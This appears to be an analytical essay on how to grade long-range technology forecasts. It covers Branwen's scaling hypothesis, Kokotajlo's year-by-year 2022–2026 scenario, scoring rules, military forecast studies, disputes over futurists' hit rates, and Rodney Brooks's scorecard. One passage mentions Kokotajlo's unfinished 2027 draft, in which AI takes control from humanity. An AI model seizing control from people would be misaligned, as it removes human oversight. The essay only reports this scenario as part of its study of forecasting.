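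The argument depends on the claim that the last small improvements in a model's predictions require the most intelligence. Branwen measured errors in bits per character, where a model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs gets it to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist gets it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7, and Branwen thought that models were still more than 0.4 bits behind them. The remaining mistakes include treating a dead character as alive or saying that ice cream melts in a freezer. Each of these is rare and affects the average very little, so on this account a model learns to avoid them only after it has learned nearly everything easier.

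Branwen listed serious doubts about this himself. The necessary text might not exist, the models might have to be impossibly large, or they might go on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. What persuaded him was that GPT-3 had stayed on the predicted curve. He extended the curve using a formula for the loss per token as a function of computation C, in petaflop/s-days:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

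GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With 1,000 times as much, the loss would be about 1.24. Branwen asked what abilities this improvement would bring and answered, "I don't know," adding that he knew of no one who did. So he could forecast the loss numerically but could say only in general terms what a model with that loss would do.

He also said that how interesting the 2020s turned out to be would depend on how much money went into scaling and how fast computing power grew. He was pessimistic about the money. In the essay's summary, he called it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, much less start an arms race. He thought that Google Brain, Google's main AI laboratory, was too practical to try, and that its sister company DeepMind preferred to reproduce the brain one module at a time. In his view, rivals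 had the budgets but lacked "the courage of their convictions." His pessimism looked right in late October 2020, because five months after GPT-3 nobody else had released a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters.

It soon stopped looking right. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts two models from 2020, 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023 that were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Its full list covers 18 countries. Branwen himself wrote in a later comment on Jones's post that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved "enormously towards scaling" since May 2020.

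Another question in the essay is whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which companies planned systems 100 times the size that combined text, video and robotics. The answer in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." That answer is fair, but it should not count as a successful forecast, because Branwen had expected the opposite.

Branwen's case shows why a conditional forecast needs a second forecast of whether the condition will be met. Suppose someone in 2020 gave a 90% chance that models would become very capable if companies scaled them up, but only a 20% chance that companies would do so. The chance of getting very capable models by that route would be 18%. The 90% forecast would look excellent today, but anyone who had planned around the 18% would have been badly unprepared. Branwen gave no such numbers, but he was also much more confident that scaling would work than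 that companies would do it. The strong form of his hypothesis is also hard to test, because companies changed their training methods as they made their models larger.

In May 2022 he published a follow-up with forecasts for the next two years, and he later added notes to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* on how they had turned out. He had correctly predicted that AI would learn to generate video next, and he expected somebody to work on music eventually. He had also expected the largest image models to become hard to fool with deliberately altered pictures, but this remained unproven in 2025 because researchers had largely stopped studying it.

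Branwen predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. About six months later, ChatGPT's success panicked them into doing so. He called this "the most important wrong prediction", but he doesn't feel bad about it, since nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a slightly better model with a convenient website would be.

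He is right that nobody could have been expected to predict ChatGPT's launch in detail. But he wrote without qualification that the companies "will be too terrified," when he could have left some room for a shock that changed their minds. In the same list, he also forecast at least one big surprise, but he didn't make his other forecasts any less certain because of it.

### A history of the future, one year at a time

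Branwen gave few dates, but Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research organisation called the Center on Long-Term Risk, dated almost all of his predictions. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026 as though it had already happened. He published it on August 6, 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

He began by writing the most realistic history of 2022 that he could. Then he assumed it was true and wrote what would follow in 2023, and so on to 2026. He contrasted this with most stories about the future, where the author chooses the ending first and arranges events to reach it. Working forwards forces the writer to make each year follow from the last. A writer who forecasts heavy demand for AI, for example, also has to forecast whether there will be enough chips.

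The drawback of this method is that the complete story is almost certain to be false. If each year's account had a 60% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier ones were, all five would be right only about 8% of the time. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and he asked anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

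Early in 2026 he went through the results with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk. The table combines what he told her in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) with Epoch AI's estimates and the user numbers OpenAI has disclosed.

| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
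| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within a year or so | OpenAI was earning at a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Leading models released in 2024 used an estimated 3 to 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda is widespread | There was much less of it than he expected |
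| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy well, appeared in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models run longer before they answer | They did |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful economic work | They do |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users |

The forecast about longer reasoning is impressive because few people outside the field were thinking about it in 2021. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can be trained to hold a conversation, and it can then write notes to itself to work towards a better answer. Several such models can then check and build on each other's work, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy" and developers now call an agent framework. He got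 the order right and the timing roughly right, though he said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years."

Kokotajlo did worse when the forecast depended on politics or construction. In his story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship had split the internet by 2026 into territories with their own software, including a separate set of online services for conservative Christians. He thinks his mistake was to extend a trend from 2021, when technology companies seemed to be moderating political speech more heavily each year. Many of them later stopped, and some changed sides. He now says he "basically missed this," but adds that his error bars on the true effect are huge because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Collier saw little sign that AI had divided people as Kokotajlo described.

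He expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) counted seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The paper also split the story's first three years into 35 predictions and graded each one.

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
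|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of predictions that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The exact percentages mean little with so few predictions, but a decline should be expected because each year's predictions depended on guesses about the years before. The evaluator also had the impression that technical predictions were more accurate than social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

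These marks are rough, because the evaluator spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions, such as "the hype is building," would be hard to get wrong. Graders can also disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and the evaluator considered this one of his best predictions, but Collier said that some companies had done so.

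One of the clearest failures was the forecast that excitement would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already reached most of the people who wanted them. Instead, the number of people using ChatGPT each week tripled between November 2023 and the end of 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post about Kokotajlo's next scenario, first says "He got it all right" and then partly retracts that claim. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than in his story, and AI played Diplomacy to a high standard about three years early.

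### The right destination by the wrong route

The Diplomacy forecast had a bigger problem than its date, which was Kokotajlo's belief that developers would create AI assistants by training language models on games. He expected them to start with Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other, and expected assistants to be playing video games with their users by 2026. The assistants arrived when he expected, but developers trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research, with little use of games. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have thought more about the business side. It is very expensive for a model to process the moving images of a video game, and the ability to play one would bring in little extra revenue.

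In March 2019, more than a year before OpenAI described GPT-3, a LessWrong contributor guessed what a future model of that name would be like. The contributor expected it in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters and about 400 gigabytes of training text. Those guesses were close. The contributor also expected OpenAI to train GPT-3 on both text and pictures, and thought it would draw pictures from descriptions and describe pictures in words at about 70% of human performance, but GPT-3 handled only text.

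When the contributor reviewed these guesses in 2020, a commenter replied that it had been sensible to expect OpenAI to work on pictures, but a mistake to assume that this work would go into GPT-3 when it could just as well be a separate project. In January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL·E, a separate model that drew pictures from text. The commenter recommended predicting results, such as models with over 100 billion parameters, because many routes lead to "relatively few outcomes of interest."

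The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would have a model that draws pictures within two years, and a 30% chance that, if so, it would be GPT-3. The forecast that GPT-3 would draw pictures by then has only a 21% chance of being right. A forecaster who writes down only this more specific forecast will probably be marked wrong and get no credit for understanding where the technology was going.

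Describing the route still helps readers evaluate a forecast. If Kokotajlo had predicted only that useful assistants would arrive in 2026, readers in 2021 could not have examined his reasoning, and would have had nothing to check until 2026. Because he explained how he expected this to happen, they could see by 2024 that developers were not relying on games, and ask whether the rest of the forecast depended on them. It is best to forecast the result and the route separately, so that readers don't reject one just because the other was wrong.

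### How much of the success was skill?

People remember accurate forecasts, just as they remember experts' famous mistakes, so luck is hard to rule out. Suppose 200 people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. About four of them would have succeeded, and those four would have received most of the attention. We therefore need to know how many people tried before we can judge how impressive Kokotajlo's forecast was.

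Probably few people wrote detailed scenarios. Kokotajlo told Collier that such forecasts are quite rare, since most people predict single events. If many such scenarios from 2021 existed, critics could also easily meet his challenge. So selection explains his success less well than it would explain a lucky guess on social media, where thousands of people post predictions and nobody counts the failures. The one-to-three-year forecast is easy to find only because its author chose to write about it again.

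The accuracy of Kokotajlo's forecast of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run of 2024 may owe a lot to luck. Someone who knew only that the answer lay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ and picked a point at random on a logarithmic scale would come within a factor of two of it about 15% of the time. Kokotajlo also had help from earlier work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose trends he extended. Release timing mattered too. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3, to February 2025. If xAI had released it two months earlier, Kokotajlo's figure would have been too low by a factor of nine.

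The 35 graded predictions were not independent, because most of the technical ones depended on a single bet that language models would keep improving and that companies would find ways to sell them. If progress had stopped in 2022, nearly all of those technical predictions would have failed together, so the number of correct predictions makes the record look stronger than it is. The bet was still a good one, and many experts would have refused it.

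Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought his story seemed about right when he published it. That suggests his advantage came largely from following a subject that most people were ignoring and drawing fairly simple conclusions. This is a skill, but it is less useful once everyone follows the subject, and insiders who had it still got dates wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several others at the two companies had expected AGI by now. He considers them a small minority compared with the people who dismissed AGI for years, and he is probably right, but they had much the same information as he did.

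*What 2026 looks like* also stops just before the most extreme part of Kokotajlo's story. In a later comment, he explained that in 2021 he had thought there was about an even chance that AGI would arrive before 2029. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes control from humanity. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the published story reasonable without noticing where it was heading.

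People have thus graded Kokotajlo's forecasts over five years of fairly steady progress, and success there is only limited evidence about a sudden break in the trend. When Collier asked him how much his record should move her towards trusting his later forecasts, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." A second scenario by the same person is a better test than another look at the first. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published one in 2025, *AI 2027*, which covers the years he had left out.

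## When does a long-range forecast count as right?

Andy Jones forecast that companies would take at most 18 months to build models 100 times the size of GPT-3, and Google released one after 40 months. The model was less than two years late, but it also took more than twice as long as he forecast. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes Jones look much better. For a forecast that spans decades, the choice between these measures can decide whether it counts as a success.

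### Three years late, by four rules

Suppose three people forecast, in 1990, 2010 and 2017, that a city would get its first driverless taxi service in 2020. The service opened in 2023, so all three missed by three years.

| Rule | Made in 2017 (3 years ahead) | Made in 2010 (10 years ahead) | Made in 1990 (30 years ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline: did it open by the end of 2020? | No | No | No |
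| Absolute error | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Error as a share of the horizon | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Actual wait divided by forecast wait | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A fixed deadline is a good rule for people who have to act on the date. If the city had closed a bus route in 2020 because it expected the taxis, passengers would have had neither for three years, no matter when the adviser had made the forecast. But anyone can satisfy the rule by naming a late enough date. A forecast of "by 2060" would have been right but wouldn't have helped the city. The rule also treats a three-year miss the same as a thirty-year miss.

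Absolute error does make that distinction, and it suits cases where every year of delay matters about equally. But it doesn't account for difficulty. The person who wrote in 1990 knew far less than the one who wrote in 2017, yet both get the same score. Forecasters can therefore improve their average under this rule by avoiding distant events.

Dividing the error by the horizon is fair to the 1990 forecast, but it also favours people who name late dates. If something turns out to need ten years, a forecast of five years is wrong by 100% of its horizon, while a forecast of 20 years is wrong by only 50%. The ratio between the forecast time and the actual time is fairer between optimists and pessimists, because both forecasts are off by a factor of two. However, it can exaggerate trivial delays. Most customers won't care if a product promised in one month arrives in three, but by this measure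 the forecast is off by a factor of three.

A LessWrong contributor gives a similar example in *dan luu on futurist predictions*. If someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, they were technically wrong. If they predicted it for 1965 and it still hasn't happened, they were also wrong, but in a very different way. Scoring by a fixed deadline counts both forecasts simply as misses, while the other three rules distinguish between them.

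When the event still hasn't happened, these measures give only a minimum error. The 2020 forecast put AGI one to three years away. More than twice the longest estimate has already passed, and the final ratio is still unknown.

No rule is best for every purpose, so forecasters should choose one before they know the result. Jones decided only afterwards that "months" meant 18 months. That was an honest reading, but a less honest forecaster could have picked whichever limit made the forecast look best.

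### Why one collection scored 14% and another 76%

Few people have checked large collections of old technology forecasts, and they used different rules. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises the earlier work and adds a new collection.

The most discouraging result in their summary comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), whose forecasts each named the year of a technological event. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came no more than 30% of the horizon before or after that year. Under this rule, the taxi forecast from 1990 would pass easily, the one from 2010 would just pass and the one from 2017 would fail. About 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at horizons of 11 years or more.

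The drop is worse than it looks because the rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. A five-year forecast had to be right to within a year and a half, and a 20-year forecast to within six years. If errors had grown in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would have stayed about the same. So either the errors grew faster than the horizon did, or more of the distant events never happened. Fye and colleagues also removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so we can infer little from the 14% about horizons longer than that.

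Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied those horizons. They searched for publications from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army research project and an adventure novel. From these they took 81 statements, such as "A robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout." Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit in between. Each statement got at least four grades. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the field best.

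Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, a system like the one it described had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The system could be in any technologically developed country, and no army had to have adopted it. They reasoned that armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon, and they did not want to mark down a forecast just because there had been no war.

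The average score was 0.76. It varied a lot between categories.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weapons against targets in view | 0.50 |
| Weapons against targets out of view | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |

The 38 statements about information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti tested this difference in two ways, and in both it was too large to attribute to chance. Statements about weapons against targets in view had the lowest score in the table, but four of the nine form two contradictory pairs. For example, one source expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on air or ground vehicles. At most one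 statement in each pair could be entirely true, so these four were bound to score badly as a group, whatever engineers built.

Kott and Perconti also give two higher overall success rates. The first is 81%, which counts every statement that was at least half true as right. Counting the seven statements that were exactly half true as wrong would reduce it to 73%. The second is 89%, which only requires a statement to describe a promising direction for research. That rate may interest a research manager, but the test is very easy to pass, because a technology can be promising for 50 years without working.

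The readiness standard raises the scores because it requires only one working system anywhere in the world and doesn't penalize a forecast if the technology arrives early. If a technology forecast in 1996 for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, since the technology came 15 years early and their rule allowed about seven. Some of the statements were also quite safe, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield.

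Other choices lowered the scores. When a source wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a statement that it would be available. They also published their results two years before the target date, so anything that appeared in 2019 or 2020 came too late to count.

The 76% and the 14% therefore measure different things. Kott and Perconti's result is somewhat encouraging for a forecaster who wants to know whether something will exist within 25 years, but it is not evidence that people can predict the year it will appear. The result also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for the wrong one.

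The difference between readiness and adoption matters for GPT-3 as well. A 1995 forecast that a computer program would be able to write a passable essay on request by 2020 would have been right by the standard of readiness, since outside developers were using GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. A forecast that 100 million people would be using such a program every week by then would have been more than three years early.

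### What other long-range collections add

Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts from 1967 about technology in the year 2000. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities rising, so forecasters could extend a trend. The military forecasts show a similar pattern three decades later, which makes this explanation more believable. But graders may also be readier to mark forecasts about information technology as correct, because a forecast like "sensors will connect to drones" can be true in many ways, whereas a forecast that tanks will be lighter can be checked by comparing their weights.

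The forecasts that Albright reviewed came from *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and about 45% of them were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. His colleague Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, agrees that past forecasters were too sure of themselves, but thinks that getting 40 to 50% of interesting forecasts right over several decades shows real insight. They can both be right, because forecasters can have real insight into the future and still be right only about half as often as they expect.

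Kott and Perconti mention two further collections of forecasts. In the first, from 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is decent evidence of skill, but the sample is very small. The second is TechCast, a long-running project whose experts forecast when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. At a horizon of ten years, its forecasts varied on average by three years in one direction and one in the other. Three years in ten is the largest error Fye and colleagues would accept.

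### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from such collections how much Open Philanthropy should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In 2019 he concluded on its website that it was difficult to learn much of value from the collections, and gave seven reasons.

The most basic problem is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from that year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A program that played chess better than any person might qualify, and so might one that could only do well on IQ tests.

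Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources had no figures for that exact year, and people disagree about where a city ends.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. In most cases there is also no baseline to compare the results with. Muehlhauser would have liked to know how well a poll of educated people, or extending past trends in a straight line, would have done on the same questions. Without a baseline, a perfect score may only mean that the forecaster predicted the obvious.

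Another of his reasons is that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them. Hardly any were set up as experiments, so when one method did better than another, no one could say why. Finally, the questions may be too different from the ones a reader faces today. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran unusually careful studies, but most of the forecasts in his best-known tournament were for one to six months ahead.

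Muehlhauser also paid for a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' work, focused on long-range forecasts. He advises against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which can produce strange verdicts.

One of the forecasts in that follow-up shows how much depends on this choice. In 1972 somebody predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast missed its deadline. The predicted date was about five years early on a 28-year horizon, an error of 18%, which would pass the 30% test. The predicted level was less than 3% too high, but the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, and the predicted rise from there was about a quarter too large. Muehlhauser lists this among the forecasts precise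 enough to judge, which is true only once the grader has decided what to measure.

He concluded that we can't judge from the old exercises how well long-range forecasting works, but he didn't claim that it is impossible. He planned to keep making forecasts with probabilities attached, so that there would eventually be a better record to study.

### Two graders, two verdicts on the futurists

In 2022, Karnofsky and the programmer Dan Luu both tried to find out how well futurists had done, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions.

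Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers famous for their stories and used only their nonfiction, to avoid picking people known for having been right. Most of the forecasts looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he was wrong that cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine, considering how little effort the three seemed to have put into their forecasts.

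Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and graded their forecasts as written. Of those Luu could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10%. Ray Kurzweil got 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

Kurzweil's score is the most striking because his supporters often say that he is right 86% of the time. The businessman Peter Diamandis, who founded an organisation with him, got this figure by counting 115 of 147 forecasts as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu went through the list of forecasts that Diamandis had cited and found that only four of the 59 he could rate were right. Near misses explain only a small part of this gap, since counting those 12 as wrong lowers Diamandis's figure only to 78%. Luu marked wrong a forecast that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s, because the technology was hopeless in 2010 and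 still poor in 2022. A lenient grader might accept any product that could translate at all.

Luu objected to several of Karnofsky's choices. Arb Research had put near misses and ambiguous forecasts into one category, and Karnofsky left that category out when he calculated the hit rates. Luu agreed with leaving out the ambiguous forecasts but argued that near misses should count as wrong. For example, if 40 forecasts are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, the hit rate is 50% without the near misses, 40% if they count as wrong and 60% if they count as right.

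Arb Research and Luu also disagreed about what a forecast is. Arb Research marked as right a passage which said that computers "may well" help people to be creative. Luu wouldn't have graded it, because it would not have been false if computers hadn't helped. His rule is reasonable, but it has the unfortunate effect of excluding forecasts in which futurists admitted doubt, even though he criticises them for being too certain.

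Even when people agree on the grades, they can add them up differently. Volunteers graded 105 forecasts that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"). The LessWrong contributor who replied to Luu excluded volunteers who had skipped many questions, then counted the true forecasts in four ways.

| A forecast is true if ... | True forecasts | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
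| its average grade is below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| its middle grade is 1 | 6 | 6% |
| its average grade is below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| its most common grade is 1 | 14 | 13% |

The highest count is more than four times the lowest, even though the grades are the same. For a forecast about cochlear implants (devices that help deaf people hear), the most common grade was "true" but the average was about 2.5. The volunteers probably interpreted "widely used" differently.

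Old forecasts often need interpreting before anyone can grade them. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door and that "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb Research took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong. A reader argued that Heinlein meant the technology would be there for any government willing to fund it. Arb Research had also marked as right a forecast that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, and the same reader objected to that grade. Arb Research changed the grade to ambiguous and paid a $10 bounty, but the reader still thought the forecast was plainly wrong.

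A success rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets that Luu counts, mostly by betting against people with extreme opinions. Luu admires the record but points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct forecasts were also the dull ones, such as that the economy would not collapse, so Kurzweil's boldness doesn't excuse his misses.

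Luu's approach is better for anyone thinking of relying on a forecast as written, especially its date. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and for that purpose it makes sense to give Asimov some credit for a near miss. But Karnofsky also used the result to defend forecasts about AI that he finds convincing, and Luu suspects this influenced his choices, nearly all of which raised the scores. His selection of writers may also have been more biased than he hoped, because, as one commenter suggested, science-fiction writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous would have had trouble staying famous.

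### Forecasts without dates

Most of the forecasts by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had no clear date, so Arb Research generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts. Without an assumed deadline, it could have marked many of them right but none of them wrong.

A forecast that something will happen "eventually" can be proved right if it happens, but it can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. Amara's law, a saying popular among technologists, has the same defect. It holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Since the law doesn't define either period, almost any history of a technology will fit it.

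A forecaster can do much the same thing by moving the date. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which would mean that people could live indefinitely. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so the date had moved 18 years in 15 years. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with a forecast of mass famine in the 1970s, and later changed it to the 1970s and 1980s. Revising a forecast can be reasonable, as long as the old one is still recorded as a miss.

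Undated forecasts can still be informative. Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that technologists are often right about what will be possible and what people will want, but much less often right about when. He thinks this makes their knowledge surprisingly hard to use. A company that launches a good idea too early goes bankrupt, and one that waits until the time is obviously right finds that somebody else has already won with the same idea.

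A forecast that gets the direction right but the timing wrong by ten years can still help some people, such as a student choosing a career or a government funding basic research. But a forecaster who predicts only a direction should get credit only for the direction, and should not later claim to have predicted a particular product.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made his forecasts easier to check than most people do. On January 1, 2018, he published forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. As he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he dates each event "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050, when he will be 95. A few forecasts have both limits. For instance, he expected some major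 city to close a sizeable area to human drivers no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

Brooks colours each date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and he leaves the original forecasts unchanged. He also doesn't accept Covid as an excuse for anyone's failed forecast for 2020. He argues that people forecast too optimistically because they underestimate how much can go wrong, and a pandemic is one of those things. If they could blame Covid, they could equally blame an engineering problem that was harder than they expected.

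Of Brooks's two main kinds of forecast, "no earlier than" is the less risky. It fails only if the event comes too soon, so it is correct even if the event never comes. Brooks wrote that a freeway lane for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021. None did, which made him "technically correct," but he admitted that he had expected such lanes and that nobody seemed to be working on them. He also said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was less than 8.5%. He now calls that forecast solid but thinks it was probably wildly optimistic.

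In July 2026, Brooks settled seven forecasts early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* because he thought the results were already clear. Six said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date, and he was right about all six. The seventh, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong because one of the two companies in the business was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights to work on a Moon landing. Seven cases don't prove much, but his one miss was also the only forecast that something would happen by a given date.

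His cautious forecasts still have some value, because in 2018 many people were promising the opposite. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) revisits 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly by executives, that he had collected in 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by now, and according to him none has. They allow a comparison with other people's claims about the same subject at the same time, which Muehlhauser couldn't find for older forecasts. But Brooks chose these forecasts because he thought they were wrong, so they aren't a neutral baseline.

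### When the future arrives in a different form

Brooks's forecasts are hardest to score when something happens that resembles the predicted event but isn't quite what he had in mind. He forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 the Google company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this," as he wrote, eight years early by his own count. He did not mark himself wrong, because the cars can ask remote staff for help when they are stuck and he had meant cars that needed no such help. He created a new category for these cases, "hemming and hawing."

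This view has some merit, because a service that depends on remote staff can fail in ways that a fully independent one would not. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks had also written in January 2019, next to a related forecast, that driverless meant nobody operating the car remotely. But the forecast in question contained no such condition, and a passenger who gets into an empty car would probably say that the driverless taxi has arrived. Someone who judged the forecast strictly by its original wording could well conclude that Brooks was too pessimistic.

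He was harder on himself over a forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he decided to count services with remote staff after all, which made it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong. The concession was probably easier to make because he was confident that the forecast would still hold. Waymo had served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have needed to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027.

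In 2018 Brooks predicted that the AI field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of large neural networks, between 2023 and 2027. He considers this correct because large language models won general acceptance in 2023. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models, which is the reverse of Branwen's view that technologists know what is coming but not when. Even after GPT-3 came out in 2020, he dismissed it in his 2021 scorecard as one of the year's "overhyped stupidities." Language models are also large neural networks themselves, so they hardly fit the words "beyond deep learning." A grader as strict as Luu would probably not give him the point.

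Setting a date for a forecast doesn't help much in judging it if the event is vague. In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), Brooks made nine forecasts about language models for the years to 2030. One was that people would build surprising things with them, good and bad, that nobody had yet thought of. That could hardly turn out to be false. Another was that there would be no viable uses in robotics that harness the models' "serious power" in "any meaningful way." This one could be shown to be wrong, but only if Brooks and his critics can agree on what counts as serious and meaningful.

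Brooks does better where he divides an event into stages. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he forecast a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Such stages matter because, as he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026, research, hype, large-scale use and economic change all move at different speeds, and people make bad forecasts when they see progress at one speed and assume the others will match it. Separate dates also make grading easier, because a robot that works only in the laboratory can count as a success for one forecast without settling the others.

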